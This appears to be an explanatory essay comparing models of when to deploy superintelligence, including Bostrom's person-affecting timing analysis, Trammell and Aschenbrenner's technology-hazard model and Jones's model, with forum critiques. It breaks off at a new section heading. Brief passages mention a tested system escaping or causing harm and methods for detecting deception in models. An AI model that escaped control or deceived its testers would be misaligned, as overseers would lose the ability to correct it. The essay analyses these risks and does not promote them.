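The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, and almost all of them (96%) wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The report raises the concern that this may not be enough, because AI could make the information behind the decision unreliable.

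Deploying superintelligence could provoke a war if a rival attacks to avoid falling permanently behind. In Binder's model, that danger counts as part of the risk of deployment, not as part of δ. If the chance of such a war is the same whenever deployment happens, it raises the total risk but does not change the best date. If diplomacy could reduce that chance over time, a longer wait would be worthwhile, because it would add to the safety gained from alignment research.

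## Bostrom's model: delay counted in the lives of people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats ordinary deaths as the main drawback of waiting, while Binder's model does not count them against waiting at all. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including aging. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation.

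The working paper takes a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people now alive. An impersonal standpoint would also count everyone who might live later, so it would give far more weight to extinction. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

### When launching beats never launching

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of catastrophe is x, an immediate launch gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

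The general rule allows for life after the launch to be better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. At a constant hazard m, life expectancy is 1/m. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and launching now is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

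x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

The 97% figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. If one person in ten lived 1,400 years and the rest lived as before, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the threshold would be 25%.

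### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, because safety research can lower the risk while people wait. As in Binder's model, suppose AI risk starts at r₀ and falls at a rate α. The expected remaining years of life with a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − r₀e^(−αt))/m₁

The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of E to zero gives the risk at which to launch:

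r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + α)

The best wait is then ln(r₀/r*)/α years, as before.

Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost Binder's δ/(α + δ), with the hazard of one person's death in place of the hazard of extinction. People in this model resemble the selfish actors in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, who accept more AI risk. In Bostrom's model, m₀ is 2.5% a year, 25 times the lower of Binder's two background hazards. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of about 10% a year, Binder's rule gave a wait of 30 years at that lower hazard, while Bostrom's gives 8 months.

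The table shows more of Bostrom's results. Progress is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

| Yearly progress | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
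| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

One entry differs from the paper. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the paper gives 14.3 years, but a commenter who recoded the model found that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years.

If the starting risk is 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, launching now gives each person a 50% chance of a very long life. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to 19%, but 21% of the people now alive have died. The chance of living to see the launch and surviving it is then 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%.

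Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favor an early launch. If progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die each year. If it is fast, the risk soon falls so low that waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when research removes 7% or 8% of the risk each year.

The model probably overstates the loss of life from a short delay. It treats 40 years of remaining life as a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. At that rate, 22% of people now alive would die within a decade. The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day (about 62 million a year) among 8.2 billion people. It is lower because most people face a low risk of death now and a higher one when they are old.

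The formula for r* still holds if m₀ is the death rate at the time of the launch. With a death rate of 0.76%, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to 6%, and the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the wait somewhat, but it is still years long. Bostrom's later models keep the constant hazard, though discounting weakens its effect.

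### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18. Discounting therefore reduces what a successful launch would gain much more than what a failed one would lose, and the threshold for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to 44%.

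Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which makes launching more attractive again. Finally, he adds risk aversion, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them. He uses a standard utility function in which a life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years has a value proportional to x^0.74, an exponent taken from studies in health economics. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by 1.67, so someone would need at least a 60% chance of success to take that gamble.

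The waits below come from Bostrom's tables for 10% yearly progress, and the thresholds follow from the formulas.

| What the model includes | Launching now beats never launching if risk is below | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
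| Discounting, better life and risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A higher discount rate can also shorten the wait. If the launch changes only the length of life, a higher rate always favors launching later, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries. But if the launch also makes life much better, an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon. If life becomes twice as good, the starting risk is 50% and progress is 10%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

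### A short pause, late in development

In the model so far, superintelligence is available from the start and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed model begins with a phase in which nobody can build superintelligence yet. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, so safety improves at a moderate rate of 5% or 10% a year.

Once the system exists, researchers can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom assumes progress of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year. By then researchers have solved the easiest problems, so progress drops back to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year from then on.

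The burst and the year after it cut the remaining risk by 48%. The next five years, at 5% a year, cut what was left by only 23%. The best pause therefore usually comes right after the system becomes available and lasts between a few months and a little over a year. The table shows how long to pause once superintelligence is available, if the risk falls by 5% a year both before the system exists and during the five slower years. The starting risk is the risk today.

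| Superintelligence becomes available | Pause if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses end exactly when progress slows, because slower progress raises the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile. Without risk aversion, this threshold is about 3% during the burst, 12% in the following year and 37% in the five years after that. If a system available now has a 50% risk, that risk falls to 35% by the end of the burst and 26% a year later. Launching becomes worthwhile at that point because the threshold rises from 12% to 37%.

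Bostrom also asks what happens if people can speed up the first phase. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the normal pace and the risk is 20%. The best policy in the model is then to skip the ten years entirely and pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes nine years earlier, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.3%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush, a position he finds abhorrent. The result on skipping the first phase supports that reading more than the recommended pauses do. But that result also depends on assumptions that favor speed. The rates of progress are guesses, and the model treats a system built quickly as no more dangerous than one that took ten years.

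The basic versions also place all AI risk at the launch, so in them a powerful system poses no danger during testing. If it could escape or cause harm while being tested, the late pause would have its own state hazard.

### When death rates change

Ordinary death rates could change around the time superintelligence becomes available. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall. Weaker AI could help people make biological weapons or could provoke a war, while new medicines need long trials before they save many lives.

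If superintelligence is available now, with an 80% risk and the same rates of progress as in the table, the best pause is 6.3 years. If the yearly hazard of death doubles, the pause shrinks to 2.6 years. If the hazard instead falls immediately to the level that superintelligence would achieve, the pause grows to 18 years, or to 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Even then, the pause eventually ends, because people who no longer age still want the better life that a successful launch would bring.

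A medical advance could affect the decision before it saves anyone. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, most could expect to live through a long delay. No more people would then die during fifty years of safety research than would now die during a wait of less than ten years.

One commenter objected that Bostrom models the possibility of extending life without superintelligence but never estimates how likely it is. The estimate could matter a great deal, since such an advance would remove much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this potential speed-up as another reason to pause as late as possible.

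Death rates also differ between people. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

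The opposite follows if life beyond about 70 adds little value, because the young then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most one month.

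### Tests that inform the decision

Safety research can make a system safer and also reveal how dangerous it is. In Bostrom's testing model, nobody knows the initial risk. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test. A system whose risk is 30% at that moment has a 30% chance of failing the test.

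Such tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If developers ran one at the start, a pass would lower the average risk from 50% to 20%, and a fail would raise it to 80%.

When tests are available, the best plan makes the launch date depend on their results. Developers launch soon after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures. If superintelligence is five years away and progress before then is 5% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

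In another scenario, where superintelligence is available now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off because safe systems arrive sooner. Bostrom notes that these benefits depend on decision-makers being willing to change their plans in response to test results.

### How a pause could do harm

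These models assume that someone can simply choose the launch date. In practice nobody controls it, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They include these:

- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Development moves to secret projects, less careful companies or less cooperative countries.
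- An exemption for national security shifts the work to the military, with less public oversight.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends.
- People remain exposed to the AI that already exists, and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, or its enforcement requires a system of control that leads to totalitarian rule.

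Most of these are claims about politics, and Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. They do show how a pause can raise the later risk instead of just postponing it. One commenter replied that several of them describe failed pauses, which is a reason to design a pause well rather than to speed up, and that a serious pause would also cover chips and algorithms.

Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which might cover the first burst of safety progress in his model but not the productive year after it. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, with a greater risk of lasting too long. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could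 agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their data centers are idle.

Another worry is that people might postpone the launch forever. A commenter argued that if the optimal wait is three years today, it will still be three years next year, because people will still have 40 years left on average. In the basic model, however, a year of research lowers the risk and shortens the remaining wait by a year. Real decision-makers may be less consistent, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but balks each time the moment comes.

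### Killing 97% so that the rest live longer

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One commenter applied this to a case in which someone kills 97% of humanity for certain and the remaining 3% then live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so this would be an improvement under the simple model, although almost everyone would find it monstrous.

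The commenter argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is, if anything, worse than certainly killing 97% of people, because the latter leaves about 250 million people who can have descendants, while the gamble will most likely leave nobody.

Bostrom replied that the 97% threshold shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes are the same. The killing would also leave some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life, which matters to anyone who cares about equality of outcomes.

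The commenter answered that the comparison also applies to the later models at lower percentages. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% yearly progress, even the basic timing model puts the best launch point at a risk of 32%. The commenter appeals to humanity's survival, and Bostrom to equality and the wrongness of killing, all of which the calculation leaves out. The comparison therefore shows that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch, though it does not refute the arithmetic.

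### People who do not exist yet

Oliver Habryka, another critic in the discussion, objected to the person-affecting standpoint itself. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. He also complained that the paper often drops the condition "if only existing people count", for example when it says that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

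Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible overall view, and that he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

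One commenter's calculation supports Habryka, because it shows that a little concern for the future changes the results a great deal. The commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The life expectancy of people now alive falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

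A 30-year wait, as in Binder's example, would lower the AI risk to about 1%. In Bostrom's model, it would also reduce the life expectancy of people now alive by about 40%, and more than half of them would die before the launch. Much of the disagreement about delay is over how many of these deaths to accept in exchange for a lower risk of extinction.

### Preferences that life-years leave out

Jan Kulveit, who also commented on the paper, argued that it misrepresents even people now alive. Many of them want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. A count of quality-adjusted years leaves these wishes out. A patient also decides for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas in the model the decision seems to rest with a planner who ignores the patient's wishes.

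Bostrom replied that the analysis can inform whoever makes the decision. He agreed that concern for children favors a later launch, but noted that concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. The paper suggests that the two roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world better. He said that wanting the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside.

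That last reply is a large concession, because if people now alive want humanity to continue, extinction also harms their interests, and a person-affecting analysis should count that harm. How much it should count depends on how strongly they want humanity to continue. Another commenter doubted that this wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and survey research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly.

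The model also includes no outcome worse than death. Several commenters feared that a few people might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are likely enough, counting life-years overstates the appeal of launching, even to someone who cares only about people now alive.

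## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: risk that depends on the level of technology

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, waiting makes AI safer, and the case against waiting depends on what else happens in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally that if existing technology is already dangerous and only better technology can end the danger, slowing down prolongs it. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their argument covers technology as a whole, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI.

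### Counting danger by level instead of by year

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A level covers everything people know how to do, so it may combine better ways to engineer viruses with better vaccines. Let h(A) be the yearly hazard at level A, and let v(A) be the speed, in levels per year, at which the world passes through it. The world spends dA/v(A) years between A and A + dA, so the cumulative hazard is

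H = ∫ [h(A) / v(A)] dA

Each level of technology adds to the cumulative hazard its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent at that level. If the world has to pass through 50 levels at one level a year, and each carries a hazard of 1% a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. At twice the speed, the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and the chance is 22%.

Faster progress still helps when the levels ahead are more dangerous than the present one, although it won't seem to at the time. Suppose the next 20 levels have a hazard of 0.2% a year, the 20 after that have a hazard of 2% a year, and every later level is safe. The table compares a steady pace of one level a year with two alternatives.

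| Path | Risk in first 20 years | Risk in first 40 years | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 3.9% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Double speed for the first 20 levels | 19.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Ten-year standstill, then one level a year | 3.9% | 22.9% | 36.9% |

Doubling the speed brings the dangerous levels forward by ten years, so the 20-year risk rises fivefold while the eventual risk falls slightly. The standstill's 40-year risk is low only because half of the dangerous levels have not yet been reached.

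In this model, concern for the near future favors slowing technology down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their slides that this reverses a common view, since people who care most about the distant future often want to slow technology down.

### Why standing still is not safe

If technology permanently stopped advancing at a level with any positive hazard, the hazard would stay constant and catastrophe would eventually be certain. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after 693 years and to 1% after about 4,600. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

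Lasting survival requires the cumulative hazard to stay finite over all future time, so the hazard rate must fall fast enough. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the eventual risk is 9.5%. A hazard rate of 1/(1,000 + t) also starts at 0.1% and falls forever, but too slowly. The chance of surviving t years is 1,000/(1,000 + t), which is 10% after 9,000 years and keeps falling towards zero.

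When the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one can. Suppose the hazard at level A is 1/(1,000 + A). If the world crosses one level a year, this gives the path above, on which catastrophe is certain. If progress instead starts at two levels a year and keeps accelerating, so that 1,000 + A = (1,000 + t)²/1,000 after t years, the cumulative hazard is exactly 1, and the chance of lasting survival rises from zero to 37%.

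A catastrophe that is eventually certain can still be very far off. A commenter in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* described a world with little danger today and a very high peak ahead, perhaps from AI. If the hazard today is 0.01% a year and getting past the peak to safety involves a cumulative hazard of 1, going ahead carries a 63% risk, while standing still carries a 9.5% risk over a thousand years and reaches 63% only after ten thousand. Going ahead is better for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives forever, but few people who care mainly about the next thousand years would choose it.

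Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept a version of this point. They note that if catastrophe is certain on every path, acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy by bringing on a permanently higher hazard.

A temporary pause is also much less risky than a permanent stop. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's essay on the paper, argues that because freezing progress guarantees eventual catastrophe, a pause "merely increases exposure time". That is true within the model, but a ten-year pause at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered later hazard by more than that. It can't do so in this model, because the danger of each technology level doesn't depend on when the world reaches it.

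### Safety that comes with time

Safety could instead improve with the calendar, whatever technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result in which the hazard at time t is A × x. Here x = 1/(1 + t)² stands for policies and tools that make every technology safer as time passes. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, and a higher k means faster growth. The cumulative hazard is

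H = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt

This equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. Acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes an avoidable catastrophe certain. The table divides their hazard by ten to make the numbers less extreme.

| Growth of technology | Cumulative hazard | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (standstill) | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| k = 0.5 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
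| k = 0.9 | 1 | 63.2% |
| k = 1 or more | infinite | 100% |

A permanent standstill is now the safest of these paths, because the hazard at a fixed level of technology keeps falling. If technology advances quickly, the world develops dangerous technologies before it adopts the policies that would have made them safe.

A temporary pause can also reduce total risk under this assumption. Suppose the present level has a hazard of 0.1% a year and each of the next 50 levels has a hazard of 1% a year, but every hazard is multiplied by e^(−0.05) each year, a fall of about 5%. Crossing the 50 levels at one a year then carries a 16.8% risk. Waiting 20 years first lowers this to 7.7%, including the risk during the wait. If the hazards didn't shrink over time, the same wait would raise the risk from 39.3% to 40.5%.

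Much of the disagreement about an AI pause is therefore about whether safety depends on calendar time or on the level of technology. A treaty takes years to negotiate however good the models are, so its benefits depend more on calendar time. Methods for inspecting a model may need that model to exist first, in which case they depend on the level of technology.

The main result also assumes that all technologies relevant to risk speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace. A pause in frontier AI training is selective in this way, since it doesn't stop work on vaccines, disarmament or most other research. It would be less selective if AI were doing much of the defensive research. The theorem therefore does not show that pausing AI raises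 long-run risk. An argument for that conclusion would also have to show that the pause would delay protection at least as much as danger.

### When progress itself is the danger

So far the hazard has all been state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add step hazard, the danger of each advance, by making the hazard rate depend on speed. With policy held fixed, their hazard rate can be written as f(A) × v^ζ, where f(A) measures how dangerous the advance at level A is and ζ determines how the danger changes with speed. Dividing by v, as before, gives

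H = ∫ f(A) × v(A)^(ζ−1) dA

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, because each experiment carries its own risk and running it sooner changes only the date. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time raises the total risk. This might happen if two new AI systems interact in ways that nobody has tested, or if the people who check new systems have too many to check at once.

The next table again uses the 50 levels and sets f to 0.01, so the risk at one level a year is 39.3% for every ζ.

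| ζ | Risk at two levels a year | Effect of going faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state hazard only) | 22.1% | Lowers risk |
| 0.5 | 29.8% | Lowers risk |
| 1 | 39.3% | None |
| 1.5 | 50.7% | Raises risk |
| 2 | 63.2% | Raises risk |

When ζ is 1, stopping permanently reduces the risk, but slowing down does not. If the world stops permanently after 25 of the 50 levels, it avoids the remaining steps and the risk is 22.1%. If it stops for ten years and then resumes, the risk is 39.3%, the same as if it had never stopped.

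A realistic model needs both kinds of hazard. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the growth rate with the lowest total risk can then be finite, but stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. For example, suppose that at speed v, each level adds s/v from the time spent there and c × v from steps that compound. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at v = √(s/c).

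If s is 1% a year and c is 0.25%, the safest speed is two levels a year, which gives a 39.3% risk over 50 levels. The risk is 46.5% at either one or four levels a year, and 65.4% at half a level a year. If c were 4%, the safest speed would be half a level a year, so a world moving at one level a year would reduce its risk by slowing down.

Below the best speed, faster progress both lowers the total risk and raises consumption. There is a tradeoff between the two only above that speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the best speed "may easily be high" in plausible models, but this does not establish whether AI development in 2026 is above or below its own best speed. That would require an estimate of how much of the hazard comes from AI models already in use and how much from training the next ones. The forecasts in earlier sections do not separate the two.

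### The existential risk Kuznets curve

The argument for speed works only if the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that it will. They propose that existential risk follows the environmental Kuznets curve, an idea from the economics of pollution. According to this curve, pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods.

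In their model, technology determines how much people could consume, and a planner decides what share of it, x, they actually consume. The rest goes to safety, either through spending or through bans on profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is

h = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. Technology raises the hazard at every stage if policy does not change. The planner discounts the future and need not care much about the distant future.

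Early on, people are poor, so an extra unit of consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth less than it will be later. The planner therefore gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and losing the future matters more, so at some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety. From then on, the planner adjusts x so that the last unit of consumption given up is worth as much as the safety gained.

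Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on a parameter, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, even unlimited consumption has limited value, and the hazard eventually shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the cumulative hazard is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it levels off above zero. Catastrophe is certain in both of these cases. Several macroeconomic studies estimate γ to be above 1.

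The 2024 version of the paper includes a simulation with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and technology that grows by 2% a year. The simulation starts in 1949, and the authors set the hazard in 2024 at about 0.1% a year. The hazard keeps rising by 2% a year until about 2049 and then falls. From 2024 onward, the chance of lasting survival is about 65%.

In the long run, the hazard in this simulation falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative hazard comes before the peak. This time of perils therefore lasts many centuries, unlike the earlier example, in which the danger ended abruptly in 2100.

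A sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, to 65.7%. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill at today's hazard would lower it by about 0.6 points if policy at each level of technology stayed the same. On these numbers, a small lasting reduction in risk would outweigh that loss. The standstill would leave the chance of survival unchanged if it permanently lowered all later hazard by 2.3%, since 2.3% of the remaining cumulative hazard of 0.43 is about 0.01, the amount the standstill adds.

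Very slow growth does more harm. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, then under the formulas there would be a chance of lasting survival only if k were above 5.

Faster growth has a further benefit in the model, because a planner who expects a richer future has more reason to protect it now. Policy can also strengthen the case for speed when progress itself is dangerous, because the planner gives up more consumption for safety while faster progress raises the danger. With the simulation's values of β and γ, once the planner has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total step hazard if ζ is below 5, rather than below 1.

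But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result assumes one safety effort can protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, while protective equipment has to be bought for every laboratory. AI safety probably includes both kinds of work. A better method for detecting deception could be used on many models, but each new model still needs its own tests.

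### What if policy is far from optimal?

The curve depends on someone choosing to spend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner list this as a limit of their argument and cite work by Shulman and Thornley that finds current policy far from optimal, even by the standards of people who discount the future. They also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this greatly understates the total because it omits costs such as those of regulation.

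Rivalry is one reason policy could stay bad. A commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post on Aschenbrenner's early work, argued that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. If so, greater wealth alone would not bring the risk down. Two rich governments that fear each other may both prefer a safer world and still race to build the same AI system.

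In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, much of the benefit of faster growth comes from reaching strict regulation sooner, so they say their paper gives no reason to oppose heavy regulation of AI. 2PM goes further than the paper when it tells executives that risk "is outrun" and that caution belongs in steering instead of braking. In the model, the planner eventually gives up a growing share of what technology could provide, partly through bans.

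### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the expectation that existential risk will fall. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think this risk is high usually have less reason than they suppose to consider reducing it astronomically valuable. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year forever. Removing all danger for the next ten years raises civilization's expected remaining lifetime from 100 years to 110. If the hazard instead falls to 1 in 100,000 a year after those ten years, the same protection adds about 9,500 years. The enormous value depends on assuming that the hazard will fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted this without much defense.

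According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but does not find it convincing. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model tied risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less may not reduce the risk from a technology that a few people can use to cause a catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the criticism applies to the early draft and that their current model withstands it. The hazard in the current model depends directly on technology. But they also assume that β is greater than α, so a society can always lower its hazard by keeping consumption fixed and putting every gain from new technology into safety.

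If technology doubles and people keep consumption constant, x halves. The hazard then falls by half if α = 1 and β = 2, but rises by 41% if α = 2 and β = 1.5. In the second case, the only way to avoid catastrophe is to let consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

I think a version of Thorstad's criticism still holds. The current model explains why a rich society would want to spend money on safety, but it assumes that enough spending can make that society safe. For AI, this means assuming that, with enough money, methods for controlling a system can improve faster than the system becomes dangerous. Nobody has shown this. The more one doubts it, the stronger the case for a pause, because faster growth would then raise the risk without later bringing it down to a safe level.

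### Jones: stopping is safe

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) assumes that AI is dangerous only while it runs. Society uses advanced AI for T years, during which consumption grows by 10% a year and the hazard is δ a year. Then it switches the AI off, keeps its gains and faces no further danger. The chance of surviving the T years is e^(−δT).

How long should the AI run? One more year raises consumption by a proportion g, in this case 10%. It also risks everyone's future with probability δ. Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple, v, of a year's consumption, so running the AI is worthwhile as long as

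δ × v ≤ g

In the United States today, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, which puts v at about 6. If δ is 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, because v rises faster with consumption when the value of extra consumption falls quickly.

| γ | AI runs for | Consumption multiplies by | Chance of extinction |
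|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the AI should never run, because 0.02 × 6 is more than 0.10. Jones invented both hazard rates for illustration, and estimates for real AI systems differ by far more than a factor of two.

On Jones's numbers for γ = 2, a one-off gamble for unlimited consumption is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 7, because a year of life has a utility of 6 today and 7 with unlimited consumption, on a scale where death counts as zero. Jones finds that large risks can become acceptable if AI greatly reduces mortality, since the value of longer lives does not fade in the same way as that of extra consumption. Bostrom's model tolerates such high risks for the same reason.

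In Jones's model, a temporary pause does not lower the eventual risk. If society still plans to run the AI for 4.5 years afterward, the risk is 4% whether it starts now or in ten years. The risk falls only if society runs the AI for less time in total or never starts it. Jones's model corresponds to the case ζ = 1, in which a standstill carries no risk.

That last assumption is hard to defend for AI systems that people keep using after training stops, or whose weights they can copy. With γ = 2, running the AI adds 0.045 to the cumulative hazard. If a hazard of 0.1% a year remained after stopping, because of copies and the knowledge of how to build more, it would add another 0.045 over 45 years.

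### Growiec and Prettner: danger that grows with consumption

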